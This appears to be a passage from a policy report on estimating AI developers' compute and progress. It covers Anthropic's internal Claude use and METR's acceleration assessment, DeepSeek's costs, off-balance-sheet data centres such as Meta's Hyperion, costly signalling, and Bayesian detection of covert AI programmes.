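That category is harder to interpret because it includes "internal use". Some of this is Anthropic's own staff running Claude, which is inference and doesn't directly train a model. Valued at customer prices, this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and in April it passed the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock compensation (Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Some of the compute that looks like training to outsiders is used to run these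 agents.

Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides how to divide it. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that frontier developers publish how they allocate compute. One of the first figures Anthropic gave was that about 6% of its research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This figure doesn't help estimate the size of the next training run.

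### Better methods

In early 2025, a common estimate was that algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of four each year, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the factor could be as high as ten.

More recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up, at least at Anthropic. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, was given access to the company's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*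 (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

METR's figure can be roughly converted into a rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose that larger training runs and better methods each used to multiply effective compute by four a year, for a combined factor of 16. A company that now makes two years of progress in one would multiply its effective compute by 16 × 16, or 256, in that year. If larger runs still contribute a factor of four, better methods must contribute a factor of 64. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the factor from better methods runs from about 9 to about 1,000.

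The table applies these rates to the example training run to show how much compute a developer would have needed a year earlier to get an equally good model.

| Assumed improvement in methods over a year | Equivalent run a year earlier (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 times | 4 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 64 times (illustration) | 6 × 10²⁷ to 7 × 10²⁸ |

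An analyst who can't choose between the last three rows is left with a range whose top is almost 200 times its bottom.

This matters much less for a known developer that released a model recently. Over two months, methods improve by a factor of about 1.3 at the slowest of these rates and 2 at the fastest, so the last release is a good starting point. A covert programme has no known release to start from, and its methods could be as good as the best public ones or several years behind.

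### Training after the initial run

Models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pre-training. Developers then train them further, for instance by having them attempt mathematical problems and rewarding correct answers. Patel and colleagues argued in January 2025 that this later stage brought quick gains in reasoning for much less compute than pre-training. This helps to explain why OpenAI's GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 although, as Epoch AI points out, it used less training compute.

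Outsiders can easily miss this later training. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, its paper did not mention how much compute the model had taken. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. In the version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of turning its earlier model V3 into R1 at about $294,000. If that is right, DeepSeek had left very little hardware undisclosed, and a developer can make a model much more capable for a sum too small to show up in any estimate of its spending.

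A finished model can also do better when it has more compute. It can reason for longer, or the developer can run many copies on a problem and pick the best answer. A developer can give its own staff far more compute than customers would pay for, so the same model may achieve more inside the company than outside it.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Its technical report put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, based on about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The H800 was a version of the H100 made for China, with the same processing speed but slower connections between chips. Many people took the figure as the full cost of the model and concluded that AI companies no longer needed so much hardware.

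DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments, as the company's own report noted. It also left out salaries, data collection and the cost of buying the chips. One of V3's main innovations, a method that cuts by about 93% the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation, took a team several months to develop. Patel and colleagues compared the $5.6 million to the price of one component in a finished product.

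By one estimate, DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, which it shared with its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer. About 10,000 were H100s and 10,000 were H800s, and the rest were apparently the weaker H20s. The estimate also included about $1.6 billion in total spending on servers and another $944 million to operate them.

The evidence for these numbers is weak. Patel and colleagues introduce the chip count with "we believe" and cite no invoices, customs records or named sources. The $1.6 billion comes to $32,000 a chip, which suggests they multiplied the chip count by a price, so it probably isn't separate evidence. Elsewhere in the article, they say more cautiously that they are confident the company has invested more than $500 million in chips. The later analysis that matched V3 to Hopper chips supports DeepSeek's account of the type of chip but can't show how many there were.

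The two sides contradict each other less than it seems. The 20,000 faster chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate could have done 2.8 million chip-hours of work in about six days. A company could own $1.6 billion of servers and still train one model on them for $5.6 million.

The case also tests the method used above for the 319,000 H100e. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so 30,000 of them add 4,500 H100e, and the whole fleet comes to about 24,500. If 5% to 60% of the fleet worked on one run for 100 days at 35% of its rated speed, the run would use between 7 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

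V3 used far less. It has many specialised parts and uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that takes 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who accepted SemiAnalysis's chip count would have overestimated the computing power used in the run by a factor of between 2 and 27. Some of the chips may also have arrived after V3 was finished, which would make the count too high for estimating this run.

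### Would anyone watching the spending have seen it coming?

Nobody could have spotted the $5.6 million. At its recent rate, Microsoft spends that much on property and equipment in about 20 minutes.

DeepSeek's fleet of chips was easier to notice. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, and DeepSeek claimed in job advertisements to have access to tens of thousands of chips. An analyst could have concluded from this that DeepSeek could train a serious model. But many other companies could have paid for a training run of V3's size, and few produced anything comparable.

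The same analyst would probably have expected DeepSeek to be much further behind than it was. A fleet of 24,500 H100e is about 6% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates, from electrical capacity, OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Yet V3 beat GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. R1 achieved results comparable to those of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, about four months after OpenAI announced it.

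DeepSeek's publications were a better clue to its capabilities than its spending was. It had described the memory-saving method in May 2024, with the previous version of its model, and SemiAnalysis had been writing about the company for months before it drew wide attention. Someone who could judge the quality of those papers had a reasonable chance of expecting a strong model, but probably could not have predicted how strong.

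### Learning from another company's model

Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. The new model benefits from the compute that went into the stronger one, but that compute doesn't appear in the accounts of the new model's developer. The article offers no evidence that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models, so it is hard to say how much of V3's quality came from distillation.

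DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work. It fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, and they learned to reason through problems step by step, which they had not been able to do before. Such fine-tuning takes very little hardware compared with pre-training a frontier model.

Followers can also save money without copying any outputs. Epoch AI points out that if most of a leader's compute goes to finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can skip most of the search. Based on OpenAI's 2024 figures, a follower that knew exactly what to do could in principle have paid $500 million for what cost OpenAI $5 billion.

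A hardware estimate is therefore likely to understate what followers can do. The leading developer gains less from distilling other companies' models, because there is no stronger public model to learn from, but it can distil its own. A small released model that is unusually good for its size may have been distilled from a larger unreleased one, although better methods could produce the same result.

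### Code written by Claude

Some evidence concerns what the models do rather than the hardware. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026)).

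A company that misleads investors in such a filing risks being sued, which makes these figures more credible than those in an ordinary announcement. But Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a large set of changes, and it acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. It also sells a coding product, which the figures help to advertise.

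The 45-fold increase doesn't mean research goes 45 times faster. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to test. Even if writing code took no time, they could only double their useful output. This point comes from the discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher. A 45-fold increase therefore suggests that engineers would not have thought much of the new code worth writing before. They may be testing many more ideas and finding good ones about as often as they used to.

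The filing reveals less about unreleased models. Anthropic's staff use them heavily, so some of the code presumably came from them, but the figures refer only to "Claude". Also, even a much better model could raise the 90% figure only to 95% or 99%.

Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads has more room to rise. The share was 26% in August, up from about 1% early in the year, though Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. This could be a useful series to follow, but its weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

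There is less information about OpenAI. Its researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month, according to an October 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That shows they found the agents worth paying for, but they could have been using a better model or just using the same one more.

The most informative sentence in Anthropic's filing may be its warning to investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Under its safety policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the confidential version of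 METR's report.

### How fast is research at Anthropic?

METR staff reviewed Anthropic's data and interviewed its employees from 12 August to 29 October. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before that, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

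Three of the models behind this result, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, were unreleased. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. An earlier estimate, published with the model Haiku 5.5, had put the pace at 1.7 times the old one, and Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included data from the new models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single large jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models therefore strengthen the case for acceleration, but they don't establish its size, because the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within METR's margin of error.

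The result also helps interpret the gap between internal and public models. If Anthropic now progresses twice as fast as before, an internal model two months ahead of the public one has a lead that would have taken four months at the old pace.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

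The AI Futures Project calculated its estimate from METR's numbers rather than making a separate measurement. Lifland and colleagues wrote it up quickly and warned that it might contain errors. The estimate describes how fast Anthropic is moving, not what Model 4 can do. It covers only one company, so it would be risky to assume the same speed-up at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Others dispute how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has every reason to buy them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

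labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast, and compute accounts for almost half of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%.

If Tadepalli is right, spending is more informative than the DeepSeek case suggests. A developer's total compute is a poor guide to the size of any single training run, but it limits how many experiments the developer can run, and so how quickly its methods improve. DeepSeek made a lot of progress with few chips partly because it was catching up.

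The evidence for METR's conclusion is mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the index may also overstate progress, because it covers tasks that a computer can grade, and AI may be improving more slowly at "messy" work.

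Some of the public evidence is weak as well. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people replied with little thought and because one person's speed can't be taken as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

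Even a developer's published estimate can leave out important uncertainty. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a confidential version that was more hesitant. In that version, Anthropic gave a best estimate of slightly under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

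## How can firms and states distort these signals?

People who read only the public version of Anthropic's risk report got a slightly wrong impression of how much AI speeds up the company's research, although nobody had lied to them. Firms and states can mislead outsiders far more, sometimes deliberately and sometimes as a side effect of ordinary business.

Firms and states can hide real activity, which makes outside estimates too low, or inflate it, which makes them too high. They can also add noise, which makes the records harder to interpret without pushing estimates in a particular direction. An analyst who knows roughly how much a company hides or exaggerates can correct for it. For example, if a company's accounts always leave out a third of its computing power, the analyst can multiply the reported figure by 1.5. Analysts can't correct for noise this way and can reduce it only by finding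 more evidence.

### Using other companies' data centres

A company can hide a training method by not patenting it, and smugglers hide chips by passing them through intermediaries. Companies can also lawfully use large amounts of computing power that hardly appears in their accounts, mostly by renting it.

Computing capacity can pass through several firms before it reaches its user. Barchart's *Google Piles On Off-Balance-Sheet Risk to Fuel Its AI Chip Push*, which relies on reporting by The Information, describes how the cloud company Fluidstack leases data centres, fills them with Google's chips and rents the capacity to Anthropic. Google guarantees the leases and would owe up to $43.8 billion if the tenants defaulted, but it records a liability of only $815 million, its estimate of the probable loss. Its balance sheet therefore shows less than 2% of the sum at stake and does not reveal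 who uses the chips.

Even companies that build their own data centres rent a lot of capacity. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $237.67 billion of non-cancellable contracts, largely for other companies' cloud capacity and for servers and data centres. Six months later it had $454.52 billion, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026).

### Meta's Hyperion campus

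A company can also keep a data centre off its balance sheet by placing it in a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own and finance a project. Meta is doing this with Hyperion, a campus under construction in Louisiana.

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital that will own a campus and lease it to Meta. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings and received about $3 billion in return, while the funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced a very similar arrangement with BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas.

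| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's share of the venture | 20% | 20% |
| Development cost | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
| First lease term | 4 years | 4 years |
| Longest possible lease | 20 years | 20 years |
| Guarantee threshold | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |
| Expected start | 2029 | 2028 |

The guarantee protects the investors if Meta leaves early. Suppose Meta ended its leases while the Hyperion threshold, which falls over time, was still $28 billion and the campus was worth only $20 billion. Meta would owe the venture the $8 billion difference if certain other conditions were met.

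American accounting rules generally require a company to include such a venture in its accounts if the company controls the decisions that most affect the venture's finances. Meta argues that these decisions are about finding new tenants or selling the buildings if it leaves, and that it does not control them. Its balance sheet therefore showed only its own investment, $2.37 billion at the end of March 2026, or about 9% of the planned cost. Meta disclosed in a note to the accounts that it could lose up to $45.99 billion. That sum includes the full guarantee, the money Meta still has to contribute and $12.31 billion of rent for the first four years.

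Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this treatment but flagged it as a critical audit matter, meaning that it required difficult judgement. *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion article in the financial magazine IFR, describes it as a close call that another auditor might have decided differently.

The arrangement could distort an estimate of Meta's computing power. The $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but no servers. It would pay for about 2.25 gigawatts at Epoch AI's rate of $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utility works, or 1.9 gigawatts at the El Paso rate of $14 billion. Meta presumably still has to buy or rent the servers. If it spends $26 billion on servers to fill a gigawatt of space in a building it doesn't own, an analyst who divides that sum by the usual $38 billion per gigawatt will get 0.68 gigawatts, about a third too low.

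However, anyone who looks beyond the balance sheet can find all of this. Meta announced both ventures in press releases and set out the Hyperion terms in its filings. The state's utility regulator also has records of the project. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, filed a motion asking the regulator to investigate the financing. The motion pointed out that the only company to have signed the electricity contract was a subsidiary called Laidley, which now belongs to the joint venture's company, Beignet. An analyst who searched for contracts in Meta's name would have missed this one, though its connection to Meta was not secret.

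### Announcing more than exists

In October 2024 Khazna, a large data-centre builder in the Middle East, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's announcements with satellite images. In the first announcement, Khazna said it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supports that claim, showing an outlined site and disturbed soil.

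In April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows parts of the foundations still missing. Builders might have made some progress in those 18 days, but images from May and June show them still working on the base, and the visible metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The Federation's study suggests the announcement was either optimistic or timed to make the project look further along than it was.

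Around the same time, Khazna said the first phase would be completed in December 2026, more than a year after its original target. An analyst who had believed the original date and assumed that the site was full of GB200s would have credited the Emirates with about 121,000 H100e that did not exist.

Companies can also announce too little. Meta first said it would spend $1.5 billion on the El Paso campus and raised this to more than $10 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026). Early announcements are therefore a poor guide to eventual spending, as they can be too high or too low. Singh's *How AI data centre spending is creating hidden debt for tech giants* reports that estimates for Hyperion have also grown, from $27 billion to more than $50 billion. However, the larger figure is Meta's expected total investment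 and may cover more than the joint venture does.

At the first Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation's study found that images contradicted permits rather than announcements. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July it obtained approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Anyone who relied on the permits that spring would have missed more than half of the turbines. The local utility's figures wouldn't have helped either, because they don't include the electricity xAI generates on site.

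### False claims about AI

Some companies exaggerate their use of AI, a practice the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) calls AI washing. The SEC settled its first such cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia in Toronto and Global Predictions in San Francisco (Fortune (2024)). Delphia had said it used machine learning to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that neither company had the AI capabilities it advertised. Together they paid $400,000 in penalties, according to Carrier Management (2024).

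The SEC later settled with another adviser over the firm's claims that it used AI to trade automatically, and this time also charged the chief executive and a board member of the parent company (Seward & Kissel, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that some company officers have since faced criminal charges alongside the SEC's civil ones.

These cases are only loosely relevant to frontier developers. A regulator can establish whether a company uses machine learning, but it would have much more trouble proving that a laboratory had overstated its unreleased model's capabilities. The laboratory could always point to some test on which the model did well.

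### Patents filed for other reasons

Companies also inflate their apparent research when they apply for patents mainly to collect a reward. In China, a company can profit from applying to patent a worthless invention if the local government pays a reward larger than the 900-yuan fee.

Other patents are useful mainly in negotiations. If a competitor sues a company for patent infringement, the company can threaten to sue back over its own patents, and the two often settle by licensing their patents to each other. A patent can serve this purpose if the competitor might be infringing it, and it hardly matters whether the owner invented or uses the technology. This may be why Anthropic bought nearly all of its 17 or so patent families instead of filing them. These patents are probably better evidence of its legal concerns than of its research.

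### Noise in the accounts

Most noise in financial records comes from companies describing similar things differently. For example, Meta counts only the first four years of rent on its Hyperion leases, $12.31 billion, among its commitments. If the rent stayed the same, a company that signed a fixed 20-year lease on an identical campus would report about $62 billion. An analyst comparing the two figures would think the second company had rented five times as much space.

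Totals for the whole industry are even harder to compare. National Law Review's *Big Tech’s AI Commitments* discusses a Wall Street Journal estimate that nine companies have about $3 trillion of AI spending and commitments beyond what their balance sheets show. It notes that companies define purchase commitments differently, can cancel some of them, and will pay others over decades. Singh cites a Nikkei Asia estimate of $1.65 trillion for five companies.

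Nikkei's figure for Meta, about $420 billion, shows how quickly these totals go out of date. It matches the sum of $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun and the $237.67 billion of other contracts in the company's March accounts. By October the leases alone had reached about $347 billion, according to The Business Times' *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers*, and leases and other contracts together came to roughly $800 billion. Some of the March leases did not start until 2036 and some ran for 30 years, so an analyst could learn very little about next year's computing power by dividing such a total by the cost of a gigawatt.

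City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* describes how Nvidia invests in companies that then buy its chips. This makes Nvidia's sales a less reliable measure of how much computing its customers would have bought with their own money. It doesn't distort a count of hardware, because the chips still exist.

### When is a signal hard to fake?

Economists have a general answer to the question of which signals to trust. A signal is informative when it is harder to send falsely than truly. In the standard example, a university degree tells an employer something about a graduate's ability, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it much harder to get one. This is called costly signalling, and the condition is

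cost of sending truthfully < benefit of being believed < cost of sending falsely

If the benefit is larger than both costs, everyone sends the signal and it means nothing. If it is smaller than both, nobody bothers.

Suppose a company would save $5 billion in financing costs if investors believed it was building a one-gigawatt data centre. Announcing the data centre costs almost nothing whether or not the company means to build it, so the announcement is weak evidence. Building an empty shell would cost about $12 billion at Epoch AI's rates, so the company would lose money by bluffing that way.

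The table applies the idea to the indicators in the earlier sections. Its judgements are rough.

| Indicator | Cost of faking it | Cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Very low, except where investors can sue | None |
| Patent application | Low | None, if the company can keep the method secret |
| Public tender | Low, though it wastes suppliers' time | Low for a military with trusted suppliers |
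| Capital spending in audited accounts | High, because it requires fraud | Moderate, through leases and joint ventures |
| Chip purchases | High | Moderate, with legal risks if the chips are restricted |
| Large data centre | Very high | Very high |

Most indicators are easier to hide than to fake, so finding a trace is usually stronger evidence that something exists than finding none is evidence that it doesn't. Patent applications are weak evidence either way because they are easy both to hide and to fake.

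A finished data centre is the hardest indicator to fake, but it is weak evidence of how the owner will use it. The owner would have spent the same money whether it wanted to train a frontier model, rent out the chips or choose which advertisements to show. Even Meta's description of its El Paso campus does not settle the question, since the company says the campus will speed up its work on AI models and also improve its core business.

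A data centre's purpose can also change after it is built. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Countries often signal their intentions through costly acts such as mobilising troops, but Patell and Guest see two problems with relying on such signals for AI. A country's leaders may be replaced or change their minds, and a sacrifice that looks convincing today may be trivial compared with what the country could gain once it has much more powerful technology. Both problems apply to data centres. For example, a government might build one intending it for civilian research, then hand it to the military five years later.

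The second problem also weakens the argument that nobody would pay for a fake. A company trying to save $5 billion would not spend $12 billion on an empty shell, but a state might if it thought the bluff could deter an attack.

### What happens when people know they are being watched?

Many of the most useful indicators were never meant as signals. The German gearbox numbers, for example, stayed reliable while the factories did not know outsiders were reading them. Once an organisation learns outsiders are using a record, it has a reason to change or remove that record. In terms of the condition above, the benefit of deceiving people rises, but doing so becomes no harder or more expensive.

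Indicators that are easy to fake or hide lose the most value when firms and states learn that analysts use them. Will DePue has explained how to find the traces that identified Blackwell chips in Chinese models, so developers can now remove those traces. But a company that learns analysts are counting its cooling towers can't simply remove them, because it still needs the cooling.

The Chinese military tenders may be an example of a source lost this way. The tenders that Probasco and colleagues had collected from 2023 and 2024 were no longer online by the time they published their study in February 2026. It is unclear whether the PLA took them down because foreigners were reading them, since the deadlines had passed and websites often delete old tenders. The study can't have been the cause because the tenders were gone before it came out, but CSET had already published its research on contract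 awards in 2025.

McFaul and Bresnick found PLA procurement requests from as late as 2026, so the PLA has not stopped publishing them altogether. It wants bids from new suppliers and can't easily reach them in secret. But it could make the requests shorter and vaguer, and outsiders might not notice how much detail they had lost.

If researchers cite every document, others can check their work, but the documents may disappear sooner. Probasco and colleagues left out the citations, partly because the material was sensitive, and invited readers to contact them with questions. That may protect the source, but readers have to take more on trust. Ruggles and Brodie did not have this problem because they described the tank project in 1947, when German manufacturers could no longer react.

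### Auditors, lenders and neighbours

In the United States, company officers who use the accounts to deceive investors risk fines and sometimes prison, and auditors risk their reputations when they approve the figures. A large listed company is therefore unlikely to invent billions of dollars of spending. Legal penalties do much less to stop a company from hiding its model's abilities, which it may generally keep secret as long as it does not mislead investors about them. They also do nothing to stop a state from publishing false figures about itself.

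Other organisations keep records too. The Hyperion deal involved several investment firms, a bank, several law firms, an insurance broker and two technical and commercial advisory firms. Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock alone bought more than $3 billion of the bonds. These investors and advisers had money or reputations at stake, so a campus that existed only on paper would have been hard to sell to them. In Memphis, the utility reported in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for 150 MW more. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with the substations in the images, and the two roughly agreed.

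A false story gets harder to maintain as the number of records grows. Suppose a company fakes a data centre and has to falsify five records about it, each with a 20% chance of exposing the lie. If the risks are independent, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five records are based on a form the company filled in, they may repeat the same lie, and the risk stays close to 20%. Analysts therefore gain more from one source the company does not control than from several that copy its figures.

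These checks can fail. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly used replica servers to deceive inspectors. States can distort the evidence more easily because one government may control the customs office, the patent office and the electricity company, whose records would then agree without being independent. A government has less control over foreign suppliers and satellite operators.

### Is it deception or ordinary business?

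Meta's financing arrangement for Hyperion looks like an expensive attempt to hide something. The bonds paid 6.58% interest, close to what risky "junk" borrowers pay, although the rating agency S&P had rated them A+. City AM puts the extra cost of keeping the borrowing off Meta's balance sheet at roughly $6.5 billion. By the logic of costly signalling, Meta must have badly wanted something in return.

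But besides lower reported debt, Meta's money bought it the option to leave the lease after four years. Large technology companies usually sign data-centre leases for at least 10 years, according to Bisnow. Meta's executives have said that they value this flexibility because they don't know how much computing they will need. The guarantee would make leaving early expensive if the campus had lost value, so the flexibility is worth less than it first appears. Meta probably wanted both the flexibility and the lower reported debt.

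Meta seems less likely to have wanted to conceal how much computing it was building. It announced the deal publicly, and did the same thing again in El Paso after IFR and others had criticised the first one. An analyst quoted by City AM similarly argued that the four largest technology investors are hardly hiding their ambitions, with more than $600 billion of capital spending forecast between them for 2026.

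One way to identify deception is to look for acts that have no ordinary business purpose, such as moving serial-number stickers from real servers to replicas. A company may rent chips to save money, keep a method secret to stop competitors from copying it, or stop publishing tenders because it has found a good supplier, so none of these acts is evidence of deceit.

Whether a company meant to mislead affects how far an analyst should trust its other records. If a record is wrong because of an accounting rule, the company's permits and electricity contracts are probably still reliable, but if the company falsified the record, it may have falsified those too. Intent may not matter to an analyst who only wants to correct an estimate. Hyperion's buildings, for example, are missing from Meta's capital spending whatever the company intended.

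Evidence of deliberate deception is sometimes mixed. Khazna overstated its progress on the steelwork in April 2025, but at about the same time it admitted that the first phase would not be finished until December 2026. A company determined to deceive people about its schedule would probably not have volunteered the delay.

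## How likely is a covert AI programme to be noticed?

Almost every sign described so far can have an innocent explanation, so an analyst who suspects a covert programme usually has to combine several weak signs. The standard tool for combining them is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

### Combining weak signs

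In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that a certain country is running a covert AI programme, and then notices three things.

| Sign | Chance of seeing it with a programme | Chance without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new building draws 10 megawatts and has no known tenant | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Servers with restricted chips vanish on their way through the country | 40% | 10% | 4 |
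| Several leading AI researchers stop publishing | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |

To combine the signs, the analyst converts the starting probability into odds. A 2% chance is odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. If the signs are independent, their ratios multiply:

0.0204 × 5 × 4 × 1.5 ≈ 0.61

Odds of 0.61 correspond to a probability of 0.61 ÷ 1.61, or about 38%. Together, the three signs have made a remote possibility a serious one, although none of them proves anything on its own.

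But the building and the missing servers may have the same cause, such as a commercial cloud company that rents out smuggled chips. Once the analyst knows about the building, the missing servers are less surprising even without a government programme, so their ratio might fall from 4 to 1.2. The combined ratio is then 6 instead of 20, and the final probability is only about 16%. Analysts who treat related signs as independent will be too confident, as CIA analysts were when they counted Iraq's magnets and machine tools as further support for their reading of the aluminium tubes.

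The tubes also show why an analyst has to estimate both probabilities in the ratio. Iraq made artillery rockets whether or not it had restarted its nuclear programme. Suppose there was a 60% chance that it would order such tubes for rockets alone, and that a centrifuge programme would have raised the chance to 65%. The likelihood ratio would then be 65 ÷ 60, or about 1.08, so the order would barely raise the probability that Iraq had a centrifuge programme.

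The starting probability matters as much as the signs. Two analysts who agree on a combined likelihood ratio of 30 but start at 0.2% and 10% will end at about 6% and 77%. Nobody has a good way of measuring the right starting point for a covert AI programme, but analysts can still use the arithmetic to identify what they disagree about.

### What is silence worth?

Suppose outsiders would notice half of all covert programmes and raise a false alarm for 5% of countries without one. Among 1,000 countries like the one in the example, 20 would have a covert programme. Outsiders would notice 10 of the 20 and raise false alarms for 49 of the other 980 countries. They would see nothing suspicious in the remaining 941, 10 of which would have a programme. Seeing nothing suspicious therefore lowers the probability of a covert programme from 2% to about 1%.

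An alarm would raise the probability that a country has a covert programme to 10 in 59, or 17%. About five in six alarms would be false, even though the method wrongly flags only one in 20 countries without a programme.

Finding no sign of a covert programme is stronger evidence that none exists when the search is more likely to detect one. If outsiders would notice 90% of programmes, finding nothing would lower the probability that one exists to 0.2%. If they would notice only 10%, the probability would stay at 1.9%, and they would learn almost nothing from the search.

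Repeating a search doesn't necessarily help. If each year's search were independent, five years without a detection at the 50% detection rate would bring the probability that a programme exists below 0.1%. But if outsiders missed the programme in the first year because they were looking for the wrong thing, they will probably miss it again in the fifth, as inspectors did in Iraq in the 1980s.

### How large a project could stay hidden?

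The chance of noticing a programme depends heavily on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can detect most unconcealed data centres down to about 10,000 H100e. Their evidence comes largely from software that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is only one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

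Cooling explains most of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100e needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. At 1,000 H100e, the owner can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 H100e, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

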